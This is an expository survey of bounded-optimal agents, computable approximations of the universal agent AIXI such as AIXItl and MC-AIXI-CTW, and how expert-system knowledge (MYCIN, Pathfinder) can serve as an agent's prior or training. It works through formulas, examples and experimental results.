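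Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If it takes longer than the simulation it evaluates, the program should just run the simulation. One could also calculate whether the evaluation is worthwhile, but that calculation takes time too, and the same question arises at every further level. Solving the metareasoning problem exactly is often harder than solving the original one.

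In practice, designers end the regress of deciding how to decide with a rule that takes little computation. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn such a rule in advance. The rule estimates a computation's value as a weighted average of its value if it were the last one before acting and the value of perfect information, minus a weighted penalty for computing. The program finds good weights by trial and error. In a task about when to stop gathering evidence, the learned rule came within about 5% of optimal performance. On average, it performed 20% better than the rule that treats every computation as the last.

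Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued in 1995 that such rules lack a theoretical basis as long as the standard is the best deliberation for each decision. No program can meet that standard, because a program also needs time to choose its deliberations. They proposed judging whole programs instead. Let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility when program $l$ runs on machine $M$ in a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal program is

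$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run. AIXI, by contrast, maximises over all policies, whether or not any machine could carry them out in time.

The regress disappears because $V$ already includes the effects of every delay. A program that spends too long deciding what to think about loses chess games on time, which lowers its value. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected result in tournament chess. The definition doesn't identify that program, so the designer has to find it, and $V$ doesn't include the designer's time.

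### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several recognition procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the best result it has.

If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program runs the procedure with the highest accuracy minus time penalty. If the deadline is random, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running any single one. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right 40% of the time, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time, and the next letter is equally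 likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. If the program uses its latest completed answer when the letter arrives, running the quick procedure and then the slow one gives a correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 36% for the quick procedure alone and 40% for the slow one alone.

| Program | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quick procedure only | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
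| Quick, then slow | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52 |

In the last row, the letter arrives with probability 0.5 between the first and sixth seconds, when only the quick result is ready, and with probability 0.4 after the sixth second.

Given $n$ procedures with a total running time of $L$, Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best sequence in time proportional to $n^2L$. They simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network. The proof of optimality covers only sequences of the given procedures, so a different kind of program on the same hardware might do better.

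### Optimality up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster computer may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves in any environment of complexity $n$. The program has the property if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

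$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. Such a program needs at most a faster computer, not a better design. Computer scientists already judge ordinary algorithms in a similar way, by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian proved that this is a special case.

The weaker definition makes it possible to handle unknown deadlines. An agent can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and use the best result so far when the deadline comes. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline $t$. The smallest power of 2 that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and running all the programs up to that one takes less than twice that long, so less than $4t$ in total. For a deadline of 5 seconds,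 the programs take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 seconds on the faster one.

If the individual programs are only asymptotically optimal, with constants $k_j$, the required speed-up is four times the largest $k_j$. The construction also needs a signal to stop, which can simply be the arrival of the deadline. If utility instead falls steadily with time, the designer must supply a level of quality at which the program should accept its result, which is Simon's satisficing with the level set by optimisation.

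### How much of classical search follows?

The strongest case for derivation is game playing. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) calculates when examining one more position must have zero value. This calculation gives four tests for skipping positions, which work much like those of alpha–beta. It also determines which remaining position to examine next and when to stop. The resulting Othello program beat an alpha–beta search six moves deep by six games to two, while examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program took to choose each position.

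Even here, much of the theory justified methods that programmers had already found. Russell concedes in a footnote that people can discover such pruning tests without the theory, as they did with alpha–beta. But the formal route doesn't overlook any opportunities to prune, whereas early versions of alpha–beta missed some cut-offs deep in the tree. Chess programs were also already using iterative deepening, which searches one move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Russell and Subramanian's construction later showed why repeating the early work wastes only a constant factor of time.

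UCT came from bandit theory, and Hay and colleagues could replace it only at the root of the search tree because they had no better rule for the positions below. The guarantees for A* and Levin tree search concern path cost and the number of node expansions. Neither algorithm's guarantees start from an agent's expected reward minus the cost of its computation.

The theory also relies on knowledge that it cannot supply itself. Russell's program evaluated Othello positions with the same function as its opponent and used statistics from the game to predict what a further search step would find. The value of computation determined how to use this knowledge.

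## Computable versions of the universal agent

Research on bounded optimality starts from a given machine and looks for the best program it can run. Hutter and several collaborators have instead started from AIXI and looked for programs that come close to it.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, a computable environment could use it to compute AIXI's next action in every cycle. The environment could then give a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes that action, and a reward of 1 in every later cycle once the agent has done anything else.

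AIXI would get nothing in this environment. Its predictions for its own behaviour converge to the truth, so the average reward it expects from carrying on falls towards 0. But the mixture ξ gives the environment some positive weight $w$, and any other action there leads to a reward of 1 per cycle from then on. The expected average reward from deviating is therefore always at least $w$. Once the expected average reward from carrying on drops below $w$, an agent that maximises expected reward must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

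A program can still approximate ξ from below. It runs all environment programs in parallel, and whenever one of them has printed the given observations and rewards, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and converges to the correct value. Nobody can tell from the total how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the right sequence later. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces estimates that converge to it, whether or not their error can be bounded. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

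Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's actions can be approximated in this sense. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either action is then fine, but a program that has only a sequence of estimates cannot distinguish a tie from a tiny difference, so it may switch between the two forever. Accepting any policy whose value is within ε of the optimum solves this problem.

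The other obstacle is the definition of value for an infinite horizon in Hutter's 2005 book, which counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops responding, and another gives 0.01 and then 0 in every later cycle. The 2005 definition assigns a higher value to the second action. A recursive definition, which adds up rewards as they arrive, assigns a higher value to the first, and Leike and Hutter showed that it also makes the agent easier to compute. The table gives their upper bounds for discounted rewards. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program ever stops.

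| Agent | Exact optimum | Within ε of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same upper bounds as the second row for agents that seek information instead of reward, at least for finite horizons, so the difficulty does not come from rewards as such.

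### AIXItl

Knowing that an agent is limit computable is not enough to know when to stop its program and act. Hutter introduced AIXItl, which has a fixed time limit, to deal with this problem. It competes only with programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle.

Hutter first considered keeping expectimax and restricting the mixture to environments within these limits, but this would guarantee very little. In chess, such an agent would be sure to match only programs that search the whole game tree by brute force, and these play badly in any reasonable time. AIXItl instead chooses among complete policies. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w_k$, its claimed value.

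1. Generate every binary string of length $l_P$ and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never claims more than its true value under ξ, whatever the history.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof, and discard those longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the response and return to step 3.

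Without the proofs, the rule would always select a program that reported a value of a million in every cycle. The next table shows how the rule treats four hypothetical programs.

| Program | True value under ξ | Claim | Proof within $l_P$ bits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | None, since the claim is false | Excluded |
| B | 7 | 6 | Yes | AIXItl follows it |
| C | 9 | 3 | Yes | Loses to B |
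| D | 9 | 9 | None, since the shortest proof is too long | Excluded |

C and D would both have been better choices than B. Hutter's optimality theorem allows for this because it guarantees only that AIXItl's claimed value is at least as high as the value claimed by any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Hutter doubts that a program above a certain level of complexity could produce good actions without some process of justifying them, but concedes that the justification may not yield a provable bound in reasonable time.

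Some programs have high claims that can be proved valid. A program can approximate the optimal value from below for a fixed number of steps and output the value reached as its claim, which makes the proof easy. More steps bring the claim closer to the optimum, so Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's, in some sense, as all three limits grow.

Another weakness of AIXItl is that it may follow a different program in each cycle. Switching programs between chess games does no harm, but a program that takes over in the middle of a game has to continue a strategy that another program started.

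### The cost of AIXItl

Each cycle runs about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each, so the time per cycle is of order $t\cdot 2^l$. If each program gets one second and can be up to 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word, one cycle takes about 10³⁰ seconds, or three trillion times the age of the universe. A computer a billion times as fast could handle programs only 30 bits longer in the same time.

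Before the first cycle, AIXItl must also check all the candidate proofs, which takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$. A proof about a program normally has to be much longer than the program itself, so checking proofs is by far the slower step. For proofs of 1,000 bits, it takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

Formally, $2^l$ is a constant factor, because it doesn't grow with the number of cycles. Asymptotic bounded optimality also ignores constant factors, which can be very large, as in AIXItl.

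### Logic and search inside AIXItl

AIXItl needs the logic that its designer adds because the first step includes a proof check. The condition on a program's claims covers all possible histories, so even a million successful tests could not establish it; only a proof can. When computing time is limited, a Bayesian agent therefore needs classical deduction as a separate component to determine which policies it can rely on.

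AIXItl does no planning or heuristic search of its own once it has its list of programs. A chess program with alpha–beta pruning may be on the list, and AIXItl would follow that program if its provable claim were the highest. But the program would be there only because the list contains every program of the right length with a suitable proof, which gives no reason to expect alpha–beta pruning or any other classical technique in particular.

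Hutter acknowledges that the construction seems to have moved the AI problem to a different level. He suggests replacing blind enumeration with advanced theorem provers or genetic algorithms, which would bring in more classical AI.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Researchers could approximate AIXI by brute force in very small environments, as Jan Poland and Hutter did in 2006 for repeated games in which each player has two moves. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version that could handle larger problems on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, using a variant of UCT that works with histories, and replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting.

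Context tree weighting comes from data compression, where Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens introduced it in 1995. It predicts a sequence of bits with many suffix trees at once. A suffix tree is a set of rules that look at the most recent bits. For instance, one rule might give the next bit a probability of 0.3 of being a 1 whenever the last two bits were 1 and 0. If a rule has applied to $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, it predicts a 1 with probability

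$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The simplest case has only two trees, each with a starting weight of 1/2. One predicts each bit without using the past, and the other uses the previous bit. After an initial 0, the agent sees 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree gives this sequence a probability of 3/128. Only ones have followed a 0 and only zeros have followed a 1, so the second tree gives the two ones a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, the two zeros the same, and the whole sequence 9/64. By Bayes' rule, the second tree's weight rises to 6/7, and the mixture predicts a 1 next with probability 11/14, or about 0.79.

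With longer contexts the number of trees explodes. There are 26 trees that look at no more than 3 bits and 458,330 that look at no more than 5. For 96 bits, the depth in most of the experiments, the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits. Context tree weighting nevertheless computes the exact average over all of them. Let $P_n$ be the weighted probability of all the bits that followed context $n$, and let $0n$ and $1n$ be the same context with one more past bit. Then

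$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{0n}\,P_{1n}$$

where $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability that a single rule for context $n$ gives to those bits. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ is simply $\mathrm{KT}_n$. The two terms cover the trees that stop at this context and those that look further back. Each new bit changes the values for only one context of each length, so an update takes 97 small calculations if the maximum depth is 96.

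Like ξ, the result is a weighted sum of environment models in which a model's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Here the description is a code for the shape of a tree rather than an arbitrary program. Veness and colleagues proved that if a fixed number of recent cycles determines the probabilities of the next response, and the trees are deep enough, the total squared error grows at most logarithmically with time. AIXI's bound is constant, but the trees' bound grows because the trees have to keep estimating the probabilities in their rules.

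### Test results

Veness and colleagues trained the agent without giving it the rules of any domain, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the resources the agent needed for near-optimal performance. The last column gives the results of using the same learned model with a simpler planner, which compares actions by random simulations and builds no tree.

| Domain | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
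|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
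| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, the agent opens one of two doors. The reward is 10 for finding gold and -100 for finding a tiger. Listening for the tiger has a reward of -1 and is right 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. The extended version is the only domain where tree search made a large difference. Veness and colleagues think an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead in the other domains.

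The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where they could be compared. But it learned slowly by the standards of classical AI, needing half a million moves to master noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. A program given the rules can play by searching the game, without any practice.

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Each cycle took up 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covered fewer than four cycles. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

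MC-AIXI-CTW needed some random actions to explore, because it looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is often too short for the value of new information to show. In the Tiger problem, the probability of a random action started at 99% and fell to about 36% after 10,000 cycles.

### Where the components came from

In 2012, Hutter called MC-AIXI-CTW the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI. Veness and colleagues present it as proof that the theory can motivate practical algorithms. The theory did determine parts of the design, in that the agent averages over models instead of relying on the most probable one, favours simple models, and updates the mixture inside each simulated future so that the planner accounts for what the agent would learn.

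Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI with two existing algorithms, UCT and context tree weighting. AIXI's equation did not lead them to this choice. They write that there are many ways to approximate each part and that they "opted to use" these. UCT was already successful in computer Go, and context tree weighting was 14 years old. Both save computation time, which AIXI's equation ignores.

Later work confirms that other choices fit the theory equally well. Kim and Lee's model-free agent, AIQI, keeps the context trees but removes the tree search. With the same horizon and depth and a restricted computing budget, AIQI did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all their experiments. A tight budget favours the agent that does less work per action, but practical agents usually have tight budgets.

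### Networks trained on random programs

Suffix trees are a very small part of the class of all programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to cover more of that class by training neural networks to predict, symbol by symbol, the output of random programs run on universal Turing machines.

This training pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Suppose half of the training sequences consist only of ones and the other half are fair coin tosses. After three ones, the sequence is a constant one with probability 8/9, so the network minimizes its average loss by giving the next symbol a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18 of being a 1. When random programs generate the training sequences, the best predictor is a version of Solomonoff's. Most of the computation happens during training, and the trained network then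 answers quickly. The experiments suggest that networks can learn universal prediction strategies this way.

A network with a low average loss can still make large errors. About one in a million random sequences begins with a particular string of 20 bits. A network could incur 1,000 extra bits of loss on every such sequence and raise its average loss by only about 0.001 bits. It would fail every time in an environment that always starts with that string. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses such failures for predictors that take no actions. Suwandi's October 2026 error bound extends this analysis to agents that act, and also allows for actions that were rare in training. In this bound, an environment's low prior weight does extra harm only if the history has already revealed which environment it is.

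Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for the highest predicted reward, which tends to favor actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten buttons never appeared in training. Each is worth 0.5, but the network's predictions for them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest prediction will be about 0.91 on average, so the planner will usually choose that button over a familiar one worth 0.8.

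Suwandi proved a limit on the damage. Let total reward lie between 0 and 1, let η again be the network's average excess loss in bits, and let δ be the probability that the agent gets into situations more than $c$ times as common in use as in training. The network's estimate of a policy's value then differs from that of the exact mixture by at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}$$

With η = 0.001, $c$ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11. Both terms are necessary in general. The theorem gives no method for achieving a small η, and a low loss on unrelated text does not establish that η is small. The training data must come from interaction with the kinds of environment the agent will face.

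### Language models with planning added

Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to current AI in their June 2026 report. Training a large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, and the approximation improves with scale. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning to the predictor. Developers already surround language models with agent scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools, search and work through a task in steps.

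Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely such scaffolding matches the ideal of prediction plus planning, and how far models trained with rewards learn to make decisions without it. They find some support here for the view that current methods can go a long way, but list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as practical weaknesses. They also write that universal AI theory is not the main force behind modern AI development.

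## Knowledge engineering as prior and as training

MC-AIXI-CTW needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses, partly because it was not given the rules. Expert systems, by contrast, could work without any training, because their builders questioned specialists at length and wrote the answers into the program. Hutter's inventory treats knowledge engineering only as a question of how to train AIXI. A designer can also put knowledge into an agent's prior, and the history of medical expert systems suggests how much work that takes.

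### MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of rules of the form "if evidence, then hypothesis". For example, if an organism grows in clumps and is gram-positive (it keeps the colour of a standard stain), this is evidence for *Staphylococcus*. Such rules are rarely certain, so each had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 that specified how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis. A factor of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves it, and 0 means it makes no difference.

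When two rules with factors $x$ and $y$ bore on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them as follows:

$$\mathrm{CF}=\begin{cases}x+y-xy & \text{if both are positive}\\ x+y+xy & \text{if both are negative}\\ \dfrac{x+y}{1-\min(|x|,|y|)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When one rule's conclusion was another rule's evidence, MYCIN multiplied their certainty factors, treating a negative first factor as 0. In an example from David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), someone who likes parties is more likely to be an extrovert (0.8), and someone who likes solo backpacking trips is less likely to be one (−0.5). For a person who likes both, the formula for combining evidence gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If extroverts are more likely to do social work (0.4), the person's factor for social work is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

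Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan originally defined a certainty factor as a share of the remaining distance to certainty. A factor of 0.7 moves the probability 70% of the way to 1, and a factor of −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. Under this definition, the order of the evidence matters. If the probability starts at 0.4, the positive evidence raises it to 0.82 and the negative evidence then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

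Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties that its authors had wanted, such as independence of order. He then asked which probabilistic quantities have these properties. The answer is the likelihood ratio, on any of a range of scales:

$$\lambda=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)},\qquad \frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\lambda\,\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The second equation is Bayes' rule for odds. If the certainty factor is $1-1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is at least 1 and $\lambda-1$ otherwise, multiplying likelihood ratios gives exactly MYCIN's formula for combining two rules. In the example, liking parties multiplies the odds of being an extrovert by 5 and liking solo trips halves them. Together they multiply the odds by 2.5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.6.

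Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This condition usually fails when there are more than two competing hypotheses. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases. If it isn't disease 3, it must be disease 1 or disease 2. A test that rules out disease 1 then leaves only disease 2, which changes the probability of a fever. MYCIN had many such sets of hypotheses.

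Heckerman also showed that MYCIN's method for chains of rules has no probabilistic interpretation, because it ignores what follows if the intermediate conclusion is false. For example, if all we know is that someone likes solo trips, MYCIN does not change its estimate for social work, even though the person is probably not an extrovert.

Despite these faults, MYCIN performed as well as experts in its field. Gregory Cooper and William Clancey found that moderate errors in the certainty factors hardly affected its performance, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the arithmetic.

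### From rules to influence diagrams

In a rule, the arrow runs from evidence to hypothesis. In a Bayesian network it usually runs from cause to effect, which people find easier to judge. Each variable $x_i$ gets a probability table that depends only on its direct causes, or parents, and the product of these tables is the probability of a complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\text{parents of }x_i)$$

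Heckerman (2023) uses credit-card fraud as an example in *Heckerthoughts*, a memoir of this period. Fraud makes a recent petrol purchase more likely. Fraud and the cardholder's age and sex all affect the chance of a jewellery purchase. If each of the five variables has two values, a full probability table needs 31 independent numbers, while a network of these dependencies needs 13. The rules of probability then give the chance of fraud for any combination of purchases.

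An influence diagram adds decisions and a utility for each outcome to a Bayesian network. For example, if an outdoor party is worth 1 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and an indoor party is worth 0.6 in any weather, it is better to hold the party outdoors when the probability of sun is above 0.6. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented these diagrams after seeing PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program that used a variant of certainty factors. According to Heckerman, Judea Pearl began to work on Bayesian networks after hearing Howard talk about influence diagrams.

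An influence diagram is a special case of AIμ in which an expert specifies the environment and the rewards by hand. The program then averages over chance events and maximises over decisions.

### Pathfinder

In the mid-1980s, critics of probability could still object that nobody had built a successful expert system with it. Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani answered with Pathfinder, a program that diagnoses lymph node diseases from what a pathologist sees under the microscope.

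Pathfinder first used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory. Its developers later switched to Bayes' rule without telling Nathwani, who was testing the program. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called it "fantastic".

Heckerman followed this up with a measured comparison in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). All three methods started from the same probabilities, which Nathwani had supplied for 51 diseases. Nathwani also judged how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, whereas mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection reduces the chance of a cure from 90% to less than 20%. The reference diagnosis for each case was the one with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's own probabilities for that case.

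| Method | Assumption or origin | Agreement with the reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | Findings are independent given each disease | 17 of 24 cases |
| Odds-likelihood | As above, and also given the absence of each disease; close to certainty factors | 17 of 24 cases |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | The first version's method | 12 of 24 cases |

Using the naive Dempster–Shafer method instead of simple Bayes was as bad for the average patient as an additional 1% risk of death. Nathwani also rated simple Bayes above the odds-likelihood method, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (a significance level of 0.07).

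The comparison measures agreement with the expert more than correct diagnosis, because the expert who supplied the probabilities also set the standard. Heckerman called the third method "naive" because its inventors, himself included, knew little about Dempster–Shafer theory, so its failure is weak evidence against the theory. He also left out two cases in which Nathwani found the observations confusing and both of the other methods gave every disease a probability of 0.

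Simple Bayes ignores dependencies between findings. Heckerman and Nathwani tried and failed to draw a single network that included these dependencies for more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes two tools that solved the problem. With a similarity network, the expert considers only pairs of similar diseases and draws a small network of the findings that distinguish each pair. A program then merges the small networks into one. With a partition, the expert groups the diseases that a finding does not distinguish and gives one set of probabilities for the group.

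Building the network took about 40 hours, and partitions reduced the number of probabilities that Nathwani had to assess from 75,000 to 14,000. In a second decision-theoretic comparison, Heckerman found that the gain in diagnostic accuracy was well worth the additional effort. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, wrote in the book's foreword that the work had convinced him that formal probabilistic methods were practical in expert systems.

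Pathfinder is the clearest case of a classical technique that researchers rebuilt on decision theory. The theory determined how to combine the expert's judgements and how to score the result, but it did not supply the judgements or a reason to invent similarity networks, which are meant to save an expert's time. AIXI's equation has no term for that time or for computation.

### Knowledge as a prior

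A designer could give a universal agent knowledge such as Nathwani's by changing its prior. Let $z$ be a text that contains the knowledge. The conditional complexity $K(\mu\mid z)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the environment $\mu$ given $z$ as input. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) calls the resulting weight $2^{-K(\mu\mid z)}$ a "subjective" prior, because it favours environments that are simple for someone who already knows $z$.

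The limit on the mixture's total squared error then falls from $K(\mu)\ln2$ to $K(\mu\mid z)\ln2$. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe a hospital's patients and their diseases, but only 100 bits given a good textbook, the textbook lowers the limit from about 6,931 to about 69.

Apart from a small constant, $K(\mu\mid z)$ is never larger than $K(\mu)$, since a program can ignore $z$. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* concludes that extra knowledge "never misguides". This is true of the bound, but some predictions can get worse. Suppose the true environment has a complexity of 100 bits and the textbook describes a different one in detail. The textbook gives the wrong environment a large weight, which may have been negligible before. The agent will make mistakes until the evidence outweighs the book. The limit of 69 still holds, but the agent might have stayed well below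 it without the book. An agent that acts may also never try the action that would expose the error.

### Knowledge as training

The other way to supply knowledge is to show it to the agent as an observation in the first cycle. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), this is nearly equivalent in theory to changing the prior, and which works better in practice may depend on the kind of knowledge. Hutter expects that AIXI could interpret this knowledge in any format after a few cycles, if a short program is enough to decode it.

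Supplying knowledge through the prior is not equivalent to supplying it through training when a robot has to survive while it learns. Hutter gives the example of a battery that works normally until it is almost empty. The robot then stops for good, so it cannot learn from the mistake. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, like the reflexes of animals, or a protected childhood.

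Knowledge can also come as labelled examples, which Hutter compares to pointing at a tree and telling a child "this is a tree". He argues that in supervised learning the examples convey the relation $R$ between objects and properties, and the agent only has to learn from the rewards to answer questions about $R$.

Suppose $R$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits. A reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit, so an agent without examples needs at least about 1,000 cycles to learn $R$. If only one answer in a hundred is right at first, a reward conveys about 0.08 bits on average, and at that rate learning would take more than 12,000 cycles. An example that identifies one of 1,000 equally likely properties conveys about 10 bits, so a hundred examples might be enough, though some steps of this argument are less certain than others.

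| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent that knows the distribution of examples and questions answers as well as possible | True by the definition of AIμ |
| After many examples, the short programs that dominate ξ contain $R$ | Plausible from coding theory, if the agent's own actions do not interfere |
| A small addition of fixed size lets such a program predict which answers earn a reward | Plausible if the program stores $R$ in a usable form |
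| AIXI identifies this addition after a few rewards | Expected but not proved |
| Without examples, the rewards must supply about $K(R)$ bits | A count of information, with no matching proof that AIXI learns this fast |

A theorem about a related task shows how far the proofs fall short of the argument. In this task, AIXI predicts a fixed sequence of bits, looking only one cycle ahead, and its only input is a reward for each correct guess. Hutter proved that it makes finitely many errors, but his bound grows like $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. If $K$ is 20 bits, that is about a million. The proof uses only the fact that each error eliminates at least one short program. Hutter suspects that the true number of errors is proportional to $K$, as it is for Solomonoff's predictor.

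### Agents that accept hand-written knowledge

The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW look only at the most recent bits of the history, which makes it hard to tell the agent anything useful. Veness and colleagues suggested replacing these bits with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). Its designer writes the predicates in higher-order logic, so a single predicate can express a condition such as "more than a tenth of the people tested last week were infected". The agent then averages over the models that these predicates can form.

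The main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people or quarantine some share of them. It received penalties for its actions and for each positive test, and a reward for ending the epidemic. Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 predicates about infection rates and past actions. These were too many for the context trees, so an algorithm first selected those that helped to predict rewards.

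When the vaccine was weak, the agent learned to quarantine people almost all the time, which ended the epidemic quickly. When it was strong, the agent mostly vaccinated. The agent did not improve when a random forest, a standard method, selected the predicates, so a long list of human-suggested predicates is of little use without a good way to choose among them.

The agent also never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice has no further effect, and none of the predicates could isolate that fact. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that better domain knowledge would solve the problem.

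The same group's later agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, can receive such knowledge while it runs. A person supplies new predicates, a program turns them into a new model, and the model joins the mixture. The difficulty is how much weight to give a model with no record. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that model $i$ gave to the reward in cycle $t$, and let $\bar p_t$ be the weighted average of these probabilities over all current models. In the version that Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested, the weights after cycle $t$ are

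$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,p_{i,t}\ \text{ for an existing model},\qquad w_i=\bar p_1\bar p_2\cdots\bar p_t\ \text{ for a new one.}$$

The first part is Bayes' rule. The second treats a new model as if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture up to that point.

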